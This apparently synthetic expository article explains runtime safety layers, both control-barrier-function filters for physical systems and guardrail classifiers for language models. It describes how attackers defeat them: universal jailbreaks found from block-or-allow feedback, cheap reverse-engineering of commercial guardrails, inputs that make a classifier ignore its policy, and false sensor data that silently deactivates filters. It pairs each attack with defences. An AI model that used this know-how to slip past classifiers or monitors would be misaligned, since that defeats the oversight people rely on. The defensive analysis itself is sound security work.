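# Runtime safety layers whose boundary is known to attackers: how they fail and how to defend them

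## What a runtime safety layer is and where its boundary lies

A runtime safety layer is a component that checks a system's inputs, actions or outputs while the system is running and blocks or changes those it classifies as unsafe. Something else performs the task itself, such as a pilot, a learned controller or a language model. The layer's boundary is the line between what it accepts and what it blocks or changes. Boundaries seldom stay secret for long, because researchers publish designs, companies release downloadable classifiers, and anyone who can send inputs can see which ones are blocked. Defenders therefore need to assess how well the layer works against an attacker who knows its boundary.

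Such layers come in two main kinds. A safety filter guards a physical system. It uses the system's current state to check the main controller's proposed command, and outputs a safe command as close as possible to the proposed one. A guardrail classifier guards a language model. It scores text, either the user's request or the model's answer, for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) connects the two and identifies their main difference, which is that today's guardrails flag and block, whereas a filter corrects. Blocking is usually a safe default in a chat window, but when a car is approaching an obstacle at high speed, a driving agent's refusal to steer can cause an accident.

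### How a safety filter decides

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this event to introduce a design with two parts. A primary controller, in this case the pilot, pursues the task. A separate mechanism monitors the system's state and the controller's commands, passes safe commands through unaltered, and overrides the rest. The mechanism's guarantee does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can verify the mechanism alone and need not repeat the verification each time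 the controller is updated.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into three parts: a monitor, which checks whether a proposed command preserves safety; a fallback policy, which can keep the system safe by itself; and an intervention rule, which determines what to send when a command fails the check. The simplest intervention rule switches to the fallback only at the last moment. This rule interferes least often, but if the main controller keeps pushing toward the edge of the safe region, the commands will switch rapidly back and forth. The alternative is to calculate the safe command nearest to the requested one at every cycle, which gives a smoother correction.

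A monitor needs more than a list of limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it has broken no limit, but braking can no longer save it. Control theorists therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no limit now, from the safe set, the states from which some course of action keeps the system within its limits from then on. The safe set lies inside the constraint set, and how far inside depends on what the machine can do. Wang and colleagues computed the safe set for a small vehicle on a race track. As the speed rises, the set shrinks away from the edges of the track, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn away.

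To calculate with the safe set, engineers describe it with a function h of the state x. The function is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so the safe set is all states with h(x) ≥ 0. The value of h measures how much room is left before the state reaches the edge.

### The barrier condition

The mathematician Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system can never leave such a set if and only if h is not falling at any point on the edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the modern method back to this result. On its own, the theorem makes a poor control rule because it places no constraint on the system until the system is already at the edge. Some earlier methods required that h never fall anywhere, which is safe but far stricter than necessary. Under such a rule, a tank could never fill, because every drop brings it closer to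 the limit.

A control barrier function settles the matter by letting h fall at a rate that depends on how much room remains:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

In words, h may fall no faster than α times its current value, where α is a positive number the designer chooses. The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh. The linear function used above is common, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on building controllers from parts, also uses it.

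This keeps the system inside because h may not fall at the edge, where h and the right-hand side are both zero. This is Nagumo's condition again. Further in, h can fall no faster than exponentially under this rule. If h starts at h(0), then after t seconds it is at least h(0) · e^(−αt), which shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. The system can get arbitrarily close to the edge, but it must slow down as it approaches.

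Ames and colleagues add that the filter can steer a real system back if noise or modelling errors push it slightly outside the set. Outside the set, h is negative, which makes the right-hand side positive, so the rule requires h to rise. This works only if the machine has a command strong enough to raise h.

Many commands may satisfy the condition at a given moment, and the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the requested command. If the requested command already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. For many machines the condition is linear in the command, so the filter can make this choice by solving a small optimisation problem in real time. Changing the request as little as possible makes sense because the filter has no information about the task, and every correction may reduce performance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues,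 2026) describes the ideal filter as one that leaves the main controller in charge whenever that controller's commands are certifiably compatible with future safety.

### A tank with a limit of 100

Take a tank with level x, which must not exceed 100. The command u is the inflow rate, in units of level per second, and nothing flows out. The room left is h(x) = 100 − x. An inflow of u makes h fall at exactly u per second, so with α set to 0.5 per second the barrier condition becomes

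u ≤ 0.5 · (100 − x)

Suppose an operator asks for a steady inflow of 3.

| Level x | Room left, h(x) | Largest inflow allowed | Inflow the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 96 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Up to level 94, the operator notices no effect from the filter. Above 94 the filter reduces the flow, and at 100 it allows none. Even an operator who constantly demanded the maximum flow, starting from level 90, could not overfill the tank. The remaining room would shrink from 10 units to about 3.7 after two seconds and about 1.4 after four.

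The boundary in this example is the whole line u = 0.5 · (100 − x), not only the limit of 100 where it ends. Anyone who knows the limit and α can compute it. α determines how early the filter begins to act. At level 90, the filter would allow an inflow of only 1 with α at 0.1 and an inflow of 20 with α at 2, even though the limit is the same. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the same setting as adjustable, from a permissive check to a supervisor that intervenes early. Mohamed, Kundur and Khalaf (2023), in *On the Use of Safety Critical Control for Cyber-Physical Security*, saw the effect in a simulated power generator, where the smaller α kept the generator further from the point at which its protective relays would disconnect it.

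The margin is the distance between the point where the layer acts and the point where harm begins, and it is a separate choice from α. If the tank overflows at 105, a limit of 100 leaves a margin of 5 whatever α is.

The arithmetic assumes that the level reading is accurate, the valve closes at once, and the filter recalculates continuously. Real filters recalculate at intervals, and Wang and colleagues caution that designers must also consider what happens between steps. For example, if the filter allowed an inflow of 5 at level 90 and did not recalculate for three seconds, the level would reach 105. This tank stays below its limit with any interval shorter than two seconds.

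### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. It describes three things a guardrail classifier can check: the request before it reaches the model, the model's internal signals while it works, or the answer before it reaches the user. The guardrail then allows or blocks, and a stock refusal replaces a blocked answer. A jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own safety training.

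A runtime safety layer usually bases its decision on a single score. In *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), the classifier is a language model whose first word is either "safe" or "unsafe". The score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" when those are the only two choices, and the system flags any text that scores at or above a threshold. A harmful text that scores below the threshold is a miss, and a harmless text that scores at or above it is a false alarm.

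Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If a defender raises it from 0.5 to 0.7, every text that scores between those values now passes, so the harmless ones stop being false alarms and the harmful ones become misses. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a classifier whose scores better separate harmful text from harmless text.

*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) reports the trade-off for one guard at three levels of strictness. At the loosest level, the guard flagged 3.3% of harmless prompts, and 56.7% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. At the strictest level, it flagged 43.3% of harmless prompts, and 26.7% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. The test used only 60 prompts, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the direction of the change matches the argument about thresholds.

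Classifiers differ in how much harmful content they miss when false flags are limited, and common summary scores can hide the difference. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares several models, each set to flag at most 5% of harmless items. The paper's own classifier, built for reviewing logged conversations, caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the same limit, even though its F1 score on requests was almost equal to that of the paper's classifier (88.5% against 88.8%). F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. The scores of reasoning models tend to cluster near 0 or 1, which leaves few useful thresholds.

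Default error rates also differ greatly between models. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran a set of models on the same balanced collection of harmful and harmless texts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Because these are two different models at their default settings, the results don't show how one model's errors change as its threshold moves. They do show that knowing a system has a guardrail is of little use without knowing both error rates.

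Which balance is right depends on how rare harm is and what each error costs. Hu writes the expected cost as

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

where π is the share of harmful content, FA the false alarm rate, Miss the miss rate, and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Rarity has a large effect. Imagine a service with 100,000 requests a day, of which 1% are harmful, and a classifier with the request figures of Iris Content Guard. It would flag 786 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 4,950 harmless ones, so about six flags in seven would be false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a similar warning for email screening, where a false alarm rate of only 1% sends 500 legitimate messages to analysts every day. This is the practical reason why a defender cannot answer every new attack by lowering the threshold: users and reviewers pay for it on each ordinary day, attack or no attack.

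A threshold chosen on test data may also behave differently in use. The same work on email and similar tasks aimed for a false alarm rate of 1% and found that ordinary ways of setting the threshold missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average, even on data similar to that used for tuning. Performance also varies by language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. On requests about general safety topics, the average score was 5.7 points lower outside English. The score covers all possible thresholds at once, so choosing a better threshold would not have removed the gap.

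People also disagree over what counts as harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a strict mode, which treats controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. In Wang and Li's comparison, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on one public test set of prompts, and 68.9 and 82.8 on another. Neither mode is the correct one, because the people who labelled the two test sets drew the line in different places. Nobody can list all the texts that a classifier's boundary divides, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how far that boundary is from real harm.

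### What an attacker can change

False data injection means replacing true measurements or signals with false ones on their way to the controller. Power grids are a standard example, since control centres steer generators using readings sent over a communication network. A safety filter is vulnerable because it rarely has access to the true state and instead uses a state estimate, which the controller computes from sensor data. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) notes that the filter's protection holds only as long as that estimate is correct.

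The usual safeguard is an anomaly detector, which predicts the next measurement and raises an alarm if the actual measurement differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold. This threshold can produce the same two errors, since a low one raises alarms on ordinary sensor noise and a high one misses small falsifications.

An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the particular defence in use, which makes it much harder to stop than a fixed list of old attacks. A layer that stops everything on such a list may still do badly against someone who has studied the layer. In their work on grids, Mohamed and colleagues cautiously place no limit on what the attacker knows about the system or its detection methods.

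### Three ways to fail

A runtime safety layer can fail because its inputs are false. The filter then correctly computes the limit for a state the system is not in, so its answer is wrong. Improving the barrier condition itself does not fix this. The defender has to protect the sensors and channels, or make the filter allow for errors in its inputs.

A layer can also fail by misjudging an input that someone has crafted, which is the characteristic weakness of classifiers. The text reaches the classifier intact but gets too low a score. Error rates from ordinary test sets are a poor guide to this risk. A miss rate of 21% describes the harmful requests in a particular test set, and an attacker does not pick requests from that set at random. An attacker who finds one wording that passes can reuse it, and the layer will then miss close to 100% of that attacker's requests.

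The remaining failure occurs when the system has been led into a state where the safety guarantee does not hold. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system departs from it significantly. If the tank has a second inlet that the model leaves out, the filter will shut its own valve at 100 but the water will keep rising. Kim and colleagues point out that a limit on the state does not by itself prevent the system from reaching a state with no safe command left. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because actions that break no rule now can lead a system to a state where it cannot avoid disaster. Pandya and colleagues argue that language-model agents face the same difficulty. A shopping agent can make a series of purchases that are each unobjectionable as text but together leave its user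 unable to pay the rent.

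## What the attacker knows, and how much secrecy helps

Whether a safety layer is secure depends on the attacker. The filter on the tank withstands an operator who demands the maximum inflow all day, but not someone who can falsify the level reading. Security engineers therefore describe the attacker they have in mind in a threat model. According to Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, a threat model states what the system guarantees, against which threats and under what conditions, and which threats it does not cover. They find that AI research is weakest at stating which threats are excluded. Ideally, in their view, the description is complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the guarantee covers it.

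### Writing the attacker down

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker of a control system by three things: what they know about the system beforehand, which signals they can read, and which signals they can change or block. An eavesdropper reads signals but cannot disturb the plant. A replay attack sends old sensor readings in place of current ones, which takes access to the data but no knowledge of how the plant works. A covert attack, as the paper defines it, needs complete knowledge of the plant, the controller and the anomaly detector. Hiding the design might therefore hinder a covert attack, but it does nothing against a replay attack.

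A chatbot's attacker is usually a customer using the same interface as everyone else, so the defender also has to state how many attempts the attacker can make, from how many accounts, and what each attempt reveals. The table describes the attacker for an imagined grid controller and an imagined chatbot, under fairly cautious assumptions.

| | Grid controller | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the layer | The grid model, the safe set and the detector's alarm threshold | The type of classifier and the topics it blocks, but not its weights |
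| Channels the attacker can alter | Readings from some substations, but not the commands to generators | The text of the request, but not the classifier or its threshold |
| Feedback received | Readings and commands passing over the network | Whether the layer blocked the request, but no score |
| Number of tries | Long observation, then very few attempts, because a failed one may raise an alarm | Hundreds of thousands, unless the provider limits them |
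| Number of accounts | One foothold in the control network | Several, because anyone can register |
| Goal | Take the grid out of its safe set without an alarm | Get usable answers to most harmful questions in one domain |

The chatbot's first and third entries follow from what providers already tell the public. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the boundary of one deployed classifier in broad terms. The classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, requests in fields such as virology and toxicology that could have good or bad uses, and a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless. When it blocks a request, the user sees the system switch to a less capable model. Anthropic could hardly hide the broad boundary or the switch, since biologists need to know what the product will do for them and would notice the switch anyway.

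Each entry changes which defences are adequate. If the grid's attacker could also alter commands to the generators, a filter that checks commands before sending them would no longer be enough, even if its measurements were accurate. If the chatbot returned a score with each refusal, the attacker would learn far more from each attempt.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short secret that the correspondents share. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Many people and machines use a cipher's design, so it will probably leak. Replacing the design means replacing equipment everywhere, while replacing a key is quick and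 cheap.

A key has to be hard to guess and easy to change, and ordinary use of the system must not reveal it. A safety layer may not contain anything that meets these conditions. A classifier's threshold is easy to change, but a threshold set to two decimal places has only about a hundred possible values, whereas a 128-bit cryptographic key has about 3.4 × 10^38. Every decision to block or allow also gives the sender some information about where the boundary lies, whereas a good cipher's output gives an eavesdropper no practical information about the key. The machine's behaviour likewise reveals the setting α in a safety filter.

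The classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are impossible to guess but slow to replace. When Anthropic moved the boundary of its biology classifier, it spent several weeks rewriting the underlying rules and also had to produce new training data and retrain the model.

OpenAI's downloadable guardrail classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard, read a written policy and apply it to new content, so a company can change its rules by editing a document (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's new safety tools*). The policy is another candidate for a key because it is private and quick to change. But the weights are public, and one danger Nolan describes is an input that makes the classifier disregard its policy. Rewriting the policy would not reliably stop such an input, because the weakness is in the weights.

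In a physical system, a sensor can sign its readings with a secret key, so that the controller can recognise a false reading sent by someone without the key. A signature wouldn't protect a chatbot, because it would only confirm that the harmful text came from the user. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent of a key is a setting that the defender draws at random and keeps changing. Without one, a defender who follows Kerckhoffs's principle has to assume that the attacker will learn the boundary, and ask how long that will take.

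### How the boundary leaks

Two studies by Arnström and Teixeira show how little prior knowledge an attacker may need. Their 2024 study of safety filters assumed an attacker who knew the system's dynamics, the safe set and the observer gain, which sets how strongly each new measurement corrects the state estimate. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2025) removed all three assumptions. Its attacker starts with no knowledge of the system, but can read and alter the measurements on their way to the controller, and can see both the commands that the filter sends to the machine and the measurements that the controller predicts.

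Arnström and Teixeira tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright. A safety filter based on a control barrier function was meant to keep the rod within 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) of upright. Under attack, the pendulum left its safe set while the state estimate stayed inside it, so the filter did not correct it. The gaps between measured and predicted values were no larger than ordinary sensor noise, so a detector that checked only their size would not have raised an alarm. But the gaps were consistently biased in one direction, and the two researchers point out that a detector designed to find this bias could catch the attack.

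The attack requires extensive access to the control system, since the attacker must see the controller's predictions and rewrite its measurements. The experiment also used a simple machine, a pendulum with only an angle and a speed to track, and doesn't show how much harder the attack would be on a power grid. Even so, a defender who had kept the model, the safe set and the gain secret but left the signals exposed would have gained only the time the attacker needed to watch the system run. Teixeira and colleagues wrote in 2012 that industrial control systems usually sent measurements and commands over unprotected channels.

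Attackers can learn about a classifier's boundary from its decisions. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that block-or-allow feedback alone was enough to find universal jailbreaks against two deployed classifier systems. The attacks took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's, from accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban.

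This exemption is why the table has separate rows for tries and accounts. At a limit of 1,000 requests a day, a single account would need almost two years to make 660,000 queries. The limit is much less effective if one person can open accounts freely, which is the reason to monitor across accounts as well as within them. The AISI result therefore shows that the information can be extracted from yes-or-no answers, but not that an ordinary customer could extract it unnoticed.

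Outsiders can also reproduce a guardrail's behaviour without seeing its weights. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports copying three commercial systems for less than $85 in fees. The copies matched the systems' rules at a rate above 0.92.

### What secrecy buys

Secrecy still has some value. Hall and colleagues argue for openness, but they concede that the intuition behind hiding a design is technically correct. If a defender builds the best available protections and also keeps them secret, an attacker has to work out how the system operates before looking for its flaws. Hall and colleagues object to secrecy as the main protection, because it leads defenders to overestimate how safe the system is.

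Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that merely knowing whether a defender's model is hardened against attack can sometimes be enough to damage its security. How much damage this does depends on the case. In their study, the defender chooses between a hardened model and an ordinary one. The attacker prepares inputs on a stand-in model, which may also be hardened or ordinary, and hopes that they will fool the real one too. The researchers compare a Nash game, in which neither player sees the other's choice before making their own, with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds.

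Publishing the classifier itself gives away much more. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, told Nolan that OpenAI's release would make it easier to develop ways around those classifiers and similar safeguards. Attacks developed on open models sometimes also work on closed ones, so the harm can extend beyond the published model. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that sharing might cause short-term pain but expected it to produce defences that are hard to get around in the long term.

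Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave a more pessimistic defense of the release, arguing that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so developers may as well have free tools that stop the less determined. This leaves out the many people in between. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures safeguards by what it would cost to defeat them reliably. In July 2026, testers could find no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for two of the four leading models tested, while the other two each broke for under $300. Some people who would spend $300 will not spend $14,000, so raising the price keeps some attackers out. The figures don't separate the effect of secrecy from that of better classifiers, and a defender who credits the whole difference to secrecy may be badly surprised when the secret gets out.

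Delaying attackers helps most when the defender uses the time to make repairs. AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its results before publishing, and withheld some details afterwards. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the work. Both companies developed countermeasures. Secrecy about the attack gave them time for repairs, and is easier to justify than permanent secrecy about a defence that no outsider has examined.

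### What disclosure buys

The main argument for disclosure is that defenders are poor judges of their own work. Hall and colleagues give the example of anonymised data. Organisations used to remove names from user records and publish them, believing this protected the users. Researchers then identified individuals in data from AOL and Netflix, which persuaded organisations to take the risk seriously and helped lead to methods with mathematical guarantees. The drawback of learning in public is that nobody can recall a dataset after its release.

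There is not yet an agreed way to judge whether AI safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare between models, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Until there is, a company that keeps its safeguards secret is asking customers and governments to trust that they work.

Hall and colleagues also identify a problem that ordinary computer security does not have. Developers often build guardrails by optimising a metric, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Publishing the metric makes it easier for people to satisfy it while defeating its purpose, but outsiders who cannot see it will only partly understand the system. This is an exception to Kerckhoffs's principle and a reason against publishing every detail of a classifier.

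Computer security researchers usually disclose in stages, first to people who can help with repairs and later to the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a version of this for classifiers. Anthropic shared its safeguard designs, known weaknesses and detailed content policies with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers could also see the classifier's scores, which the public cannot, and they tested versions not yet released. They found several serious flaws, including a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of patching the single fault. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI also supplied non-public tools and details of its safeguards.

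Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, and there was no comparison team without the privileged information. But the logic is sound, because a test that gives its testers more knowledge than a real attacker is likely to have will tend to understate the layer's security, which is the safer error. It also lets a defender keep scores and known weaknesses from the public while still having testers examine them.

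The arrangement is voluntary for companies. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that AISI would not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that AISI would not receive new models from either company, the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined. AISI can still find flaws after a launch, but by then the safeguards are in use and attackers can look for the same flaws.

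## Keeping a safety filter sound when its measurements are false

False measurements can make a safety filter pass an unsafe command even when the filter calculates correctly. In the earlier tank example, the limit is 100 and α is 0.5. Suppose the true level is 98, but false readings have lowered the estimate to 94. The largest safe inflow is 0.5 · (100 − 98) = 1, but the filter computes 0.5 · (100 − 94) = 3, so it passes the operator's request for an inflow of 3 unchanged. If the estimate stays 4 units too low, the inflow will not stop until the true level is close to 104. A tank that overflows at 105 would stay just below that level, but an error of 6 would make it overflow.

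A defender who is sure that the estimate is never wrong by more than 4 can run the filter with a limit of 96. At an estimate of 94, the filter then allows 0.5 · (96 − 94) = 1, which is the right answer for the true level. However, the operator can fill the tank only to 96 even when the readings are accurate. The bound of 4 is also hard to justify, because an attacker need not stay within the error listed on the gauge's data sheet.

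### What it takes to deactivate a filter

Arnström and Teixeira (2024) call a filter deactivated when it would accept at least one command that is unsafe in the true state. The tank's filter is deactivated at an estimate of 94, because it would accept any inflow between 1 and 3. The attacker in their study can replace every measurement and knows the current state estimate and the detector's alarm threshold.

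The simulation used a double integrator, a textbook system in which an object moves along a line and the command sets its acceleration. The object had to stay on one side of a fixed point. The main controller constantly commanded full acceleration towards that point, so only the filter could prevent a crossing. The object crossed the point during the three simulated seconds, while the state estimate stayed inside the safe set. The anomaly detector, which checked only the size of the gap between measured and predicted values, raised no alarm.

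In the simulation, false readings deactivated the filter when their errors all pointed in the same direction, but not when errors of the same size pointed in random directions. The object also left the safe set sooner when the system measured both position and speed than when it measured position alone, because the attacker could falsify both. Extra sensors help only if there are some that the attacker cannot falsify.

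Arnström and Teixeira point out that deactivating the filter causes harm only if an unsafe command also arrives. If the operator never requests an inflow above 1, the tank will not overfill even with the filter deactivated. But an unverified main controller may issue an unsafe command without any help from an attacker. In the simulation, the request was unsafe throughout, so the result shows that the filter's protection can disappear without an alarm, but not how hard it is to cause harm when the main controller issues only safe commands.

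### A detector that looks at direction

Arnström and Teixeira also propose a detector for such falsification. Each new measurement moves the state estimate slightly, and the detector scores how closely that movement lines up with the direction in which h, the room left before the edge, increases. A score near 1 means that the measurement has moved the estimate towards apparent safety, and a negative score means that it has moved it towards the edge. Ordinary noise moves the estimate both ways, so its scores largely cancel over time, whereas readings chosen to deactivate the filter keep moving it towards apparent safety. In the tank, ordinary noise puts the gauge's readings sometimes above and sometimes below the predicted level, while falsified readings are repeatedly below it.

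In the simulation, the detector averaged the score over a quarter of a second and raised an alarm when the average exceeded 0.9. It caught the attack after about 0.2 seconds and raised no alarm for the random falsifications, which had not stopped the filter from working. The detector needs little extra computation because it mostly reuses quantities that the filter and estimator already need.

The evidence for the detector is thin, however. The attack in the test was not designed to evade it, and an adaptive attacker could use a weaker bias that stays under the threshold, unless the defender also varies the threshold at random. The test also did not measure how often the detector would raise false alarms in a real plant, where the model is never exact. For example, a slow leak missing from the model would also make a tank's level read lower than predicted every time, and the detector could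 not distinguish the leak from an attack. Arnström and Teixeira propose the detector as an addition to the usual check on size, which seems right.

### Calculating the margin

Even a detector that misses an attack limits the attacker, because larger falsifications would raise the alarm. In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) use this limit to calculate a margin, a bound on the estimation error that holds whatever strategy the attacker chooses. They assume a linear system, disturbances of limited size, and an attacker who controls every sensor but wants to stay undetected.

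In their example, a system with two state variables, the error stays below 1.22 in normal operation. Under attack the bound is 19.37. It is the sum of two parts:

error bound under attack ≈ 5.0 + 8.4 · (alarm threshold)

The first part of the error bound comes from ordinary disturbances. Normally the estimator corrects for them, but under attack the true measurements no longer reach it and the errors accumulate. The second part comes from falsifications too small to trigger the alarm. The alarm threshold in the example was about 1.72, the level calculated to rule out false alarms. Lowering it shrinks only the second part, so even a threshold of zero would leave an error bound of 5.0, about four times the normal one.

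Stafström and colleagues then ran a safety filter with each margin. With the normal margin of 1.22, the system stayed safe until the attack began, after which the attacker steered it to an unsafe state and kept it there. The disturbances in this simulation were random, so the attacker did not need unusually unfavorable ones. With the margin of 19.37, the system stayed safe with and without the attack. A filter with a proof of robustness can therefore still fail if the proof uses an error bound measured when there was no attack.

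A margin sixteen times the normal one may make a machine useless. One way to reduce it is to accept some false alarms. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated systems, the defender could often cut the threshold to 75% of the no-false-alarm level without significantly more alarms. Another way is to redesign the estimator so that the attacker gains less from each false measurement. An estimator that ignored measurements entirely would be immune to false ones, but it would also lose the information in true ones. On 100 random systems, the redesign brought the bound under attack closer to the normal one but usually made the estimate worse in normal operation.

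No finite margin is enough for an unstable system, one that diverges unless a controller keeps correcting it, because an attacker who controls all the sensors can make the estimation error grow without limit and still avoid the alarm. Unstable systems include upright pendulums and many aircraft and walking robots. Stafström and colleagues conclude that they need a local controller that stabilises them without using the attacked channel.

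### When the error exceeds the margin

The bound may be wrong, so it also matters how a filter behaves when the error is larger than planned. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a term ρ to the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h + ρ

The filter evaluates this at the estimated state. The size of ρ depends on how strongly the command can affect h, because a wrong estimate does its damage by producing a wrong command. In the tank the inflow always affects h equally, so ρ is a constant. An estimation error of 4 shifts the computed inflow by 0.5 · 4 = 2, and setting ρ to 2 gives

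u ≤ 0.5 · (100 − x) − 2 = 0.5 · (96 − x)

where x is now the estimated level. This is the same rule as lowering the limit to 96. If the error turns out to be 6, the true level can approach 102 but not pass it.

The general guarantee likewise keeps the system in its original safe set when errors are small, and in an enlarged set whose size depends on the error when they are larger. The designer can build the filter without knowing a bound on the error, and needs one only to calculate which guarantee applies. An earlier method, the measurement-robust control barrier function, requires the bound in advance. It keeps the system in the original set as long as errors stay within the bound, but for some systems no such function exists even though an ordinary control barrier function does.

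Nanayakkara and colleagues show that the robust version exists whenever an ordinary one does, provided that there is no limit on the strength of the commands, but real valves and motors have limits. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) covers systems with both limited commands and bounded estimation error. It proves that if the estimate stays within a suitable smaller set, the true state is in the safe set and at least one safe controller is available. Both works take the size of the error as given rather than deriving it from what an attacker can do. A defender who uses them against false data therefore still has to supply that figure, for example from the calculation by Stafström and colleagues.

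### Redundant sensors and secure state reconstruction

A defender can often avoid a large margin by assuming that the attacker controls only some of the sensors. For example, suppose the tank's true level is 98 and one gauge falsely reads 94. The defender assumes that at most one gauge is false but does not know which one.

| Gauges | Readings | Levels that remain plausible | Inflow that is safe for all of them |
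|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94 | Any level | 0 |
| Two | 94, 98 | 94 or 98 | 1 |
| Three | 94, 98, 98 | 98 | 1 |

An ordinary filter with one gauge would accept the reading of 94 and allow an inflow of 3. With two gauges, the defender cannot tell which reading is true but can choose an inflow that is safe either way. With a third gauge, the defender can tell which reading is false and avoid shutting the valve unnecessarily. If the false gauge read 100 instead of 94, a filter with only two gauges would have to shut the valve even though the inflow was safe.

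Most machines have sensors that measure different things, such as position, speed and heading, rather than three copies of every sensor. The machine's physics links these quantities, and secure state reconstruction uses those links. The software takes a short history of commands and measurements and assumes that at most s sensors give false readings. For every group that leaves out s sensors, it calculates the state that would explain the readings, then uses a model of the machine to check whether that state predicts the rest of the group's history. It discards groups whose readings contradict one another. The true state always remains among the candidates, because at least one group contains only sensors with true readings, but false states may remain too.

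How many plausible states remain depends on a property called sparse observability. A system is s-sparse observable if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any s of them are removed. The list of plausible states is then finite, as with two gauges. If the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2s are removed, only the true state remains, as with three gauges. The factor of two is needed because s false sensors can match a wrong state, and enough uncorrupted sensors must be left to rule it out.

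A secure safety filter then sends the command closest to the requested one that satisfies the barrier condition for every plausible state. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows everything about the system and its defences but can alter at most s sensors, always the same ones. It proves that with an exact model and the higher level of redundancy, the system stays safe. With the lower level, the system stays safe only if at every moment some command satisfies the barrier condition for every plausible state. A tank always has such a command because closing the valve is safe at any fill level, but a vehicle may not, since braking hard could be right for one plausible position and wrong for another. Tan, Ong and colleagues say it is generally difficult to check in advance whether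 such a command will always exist.

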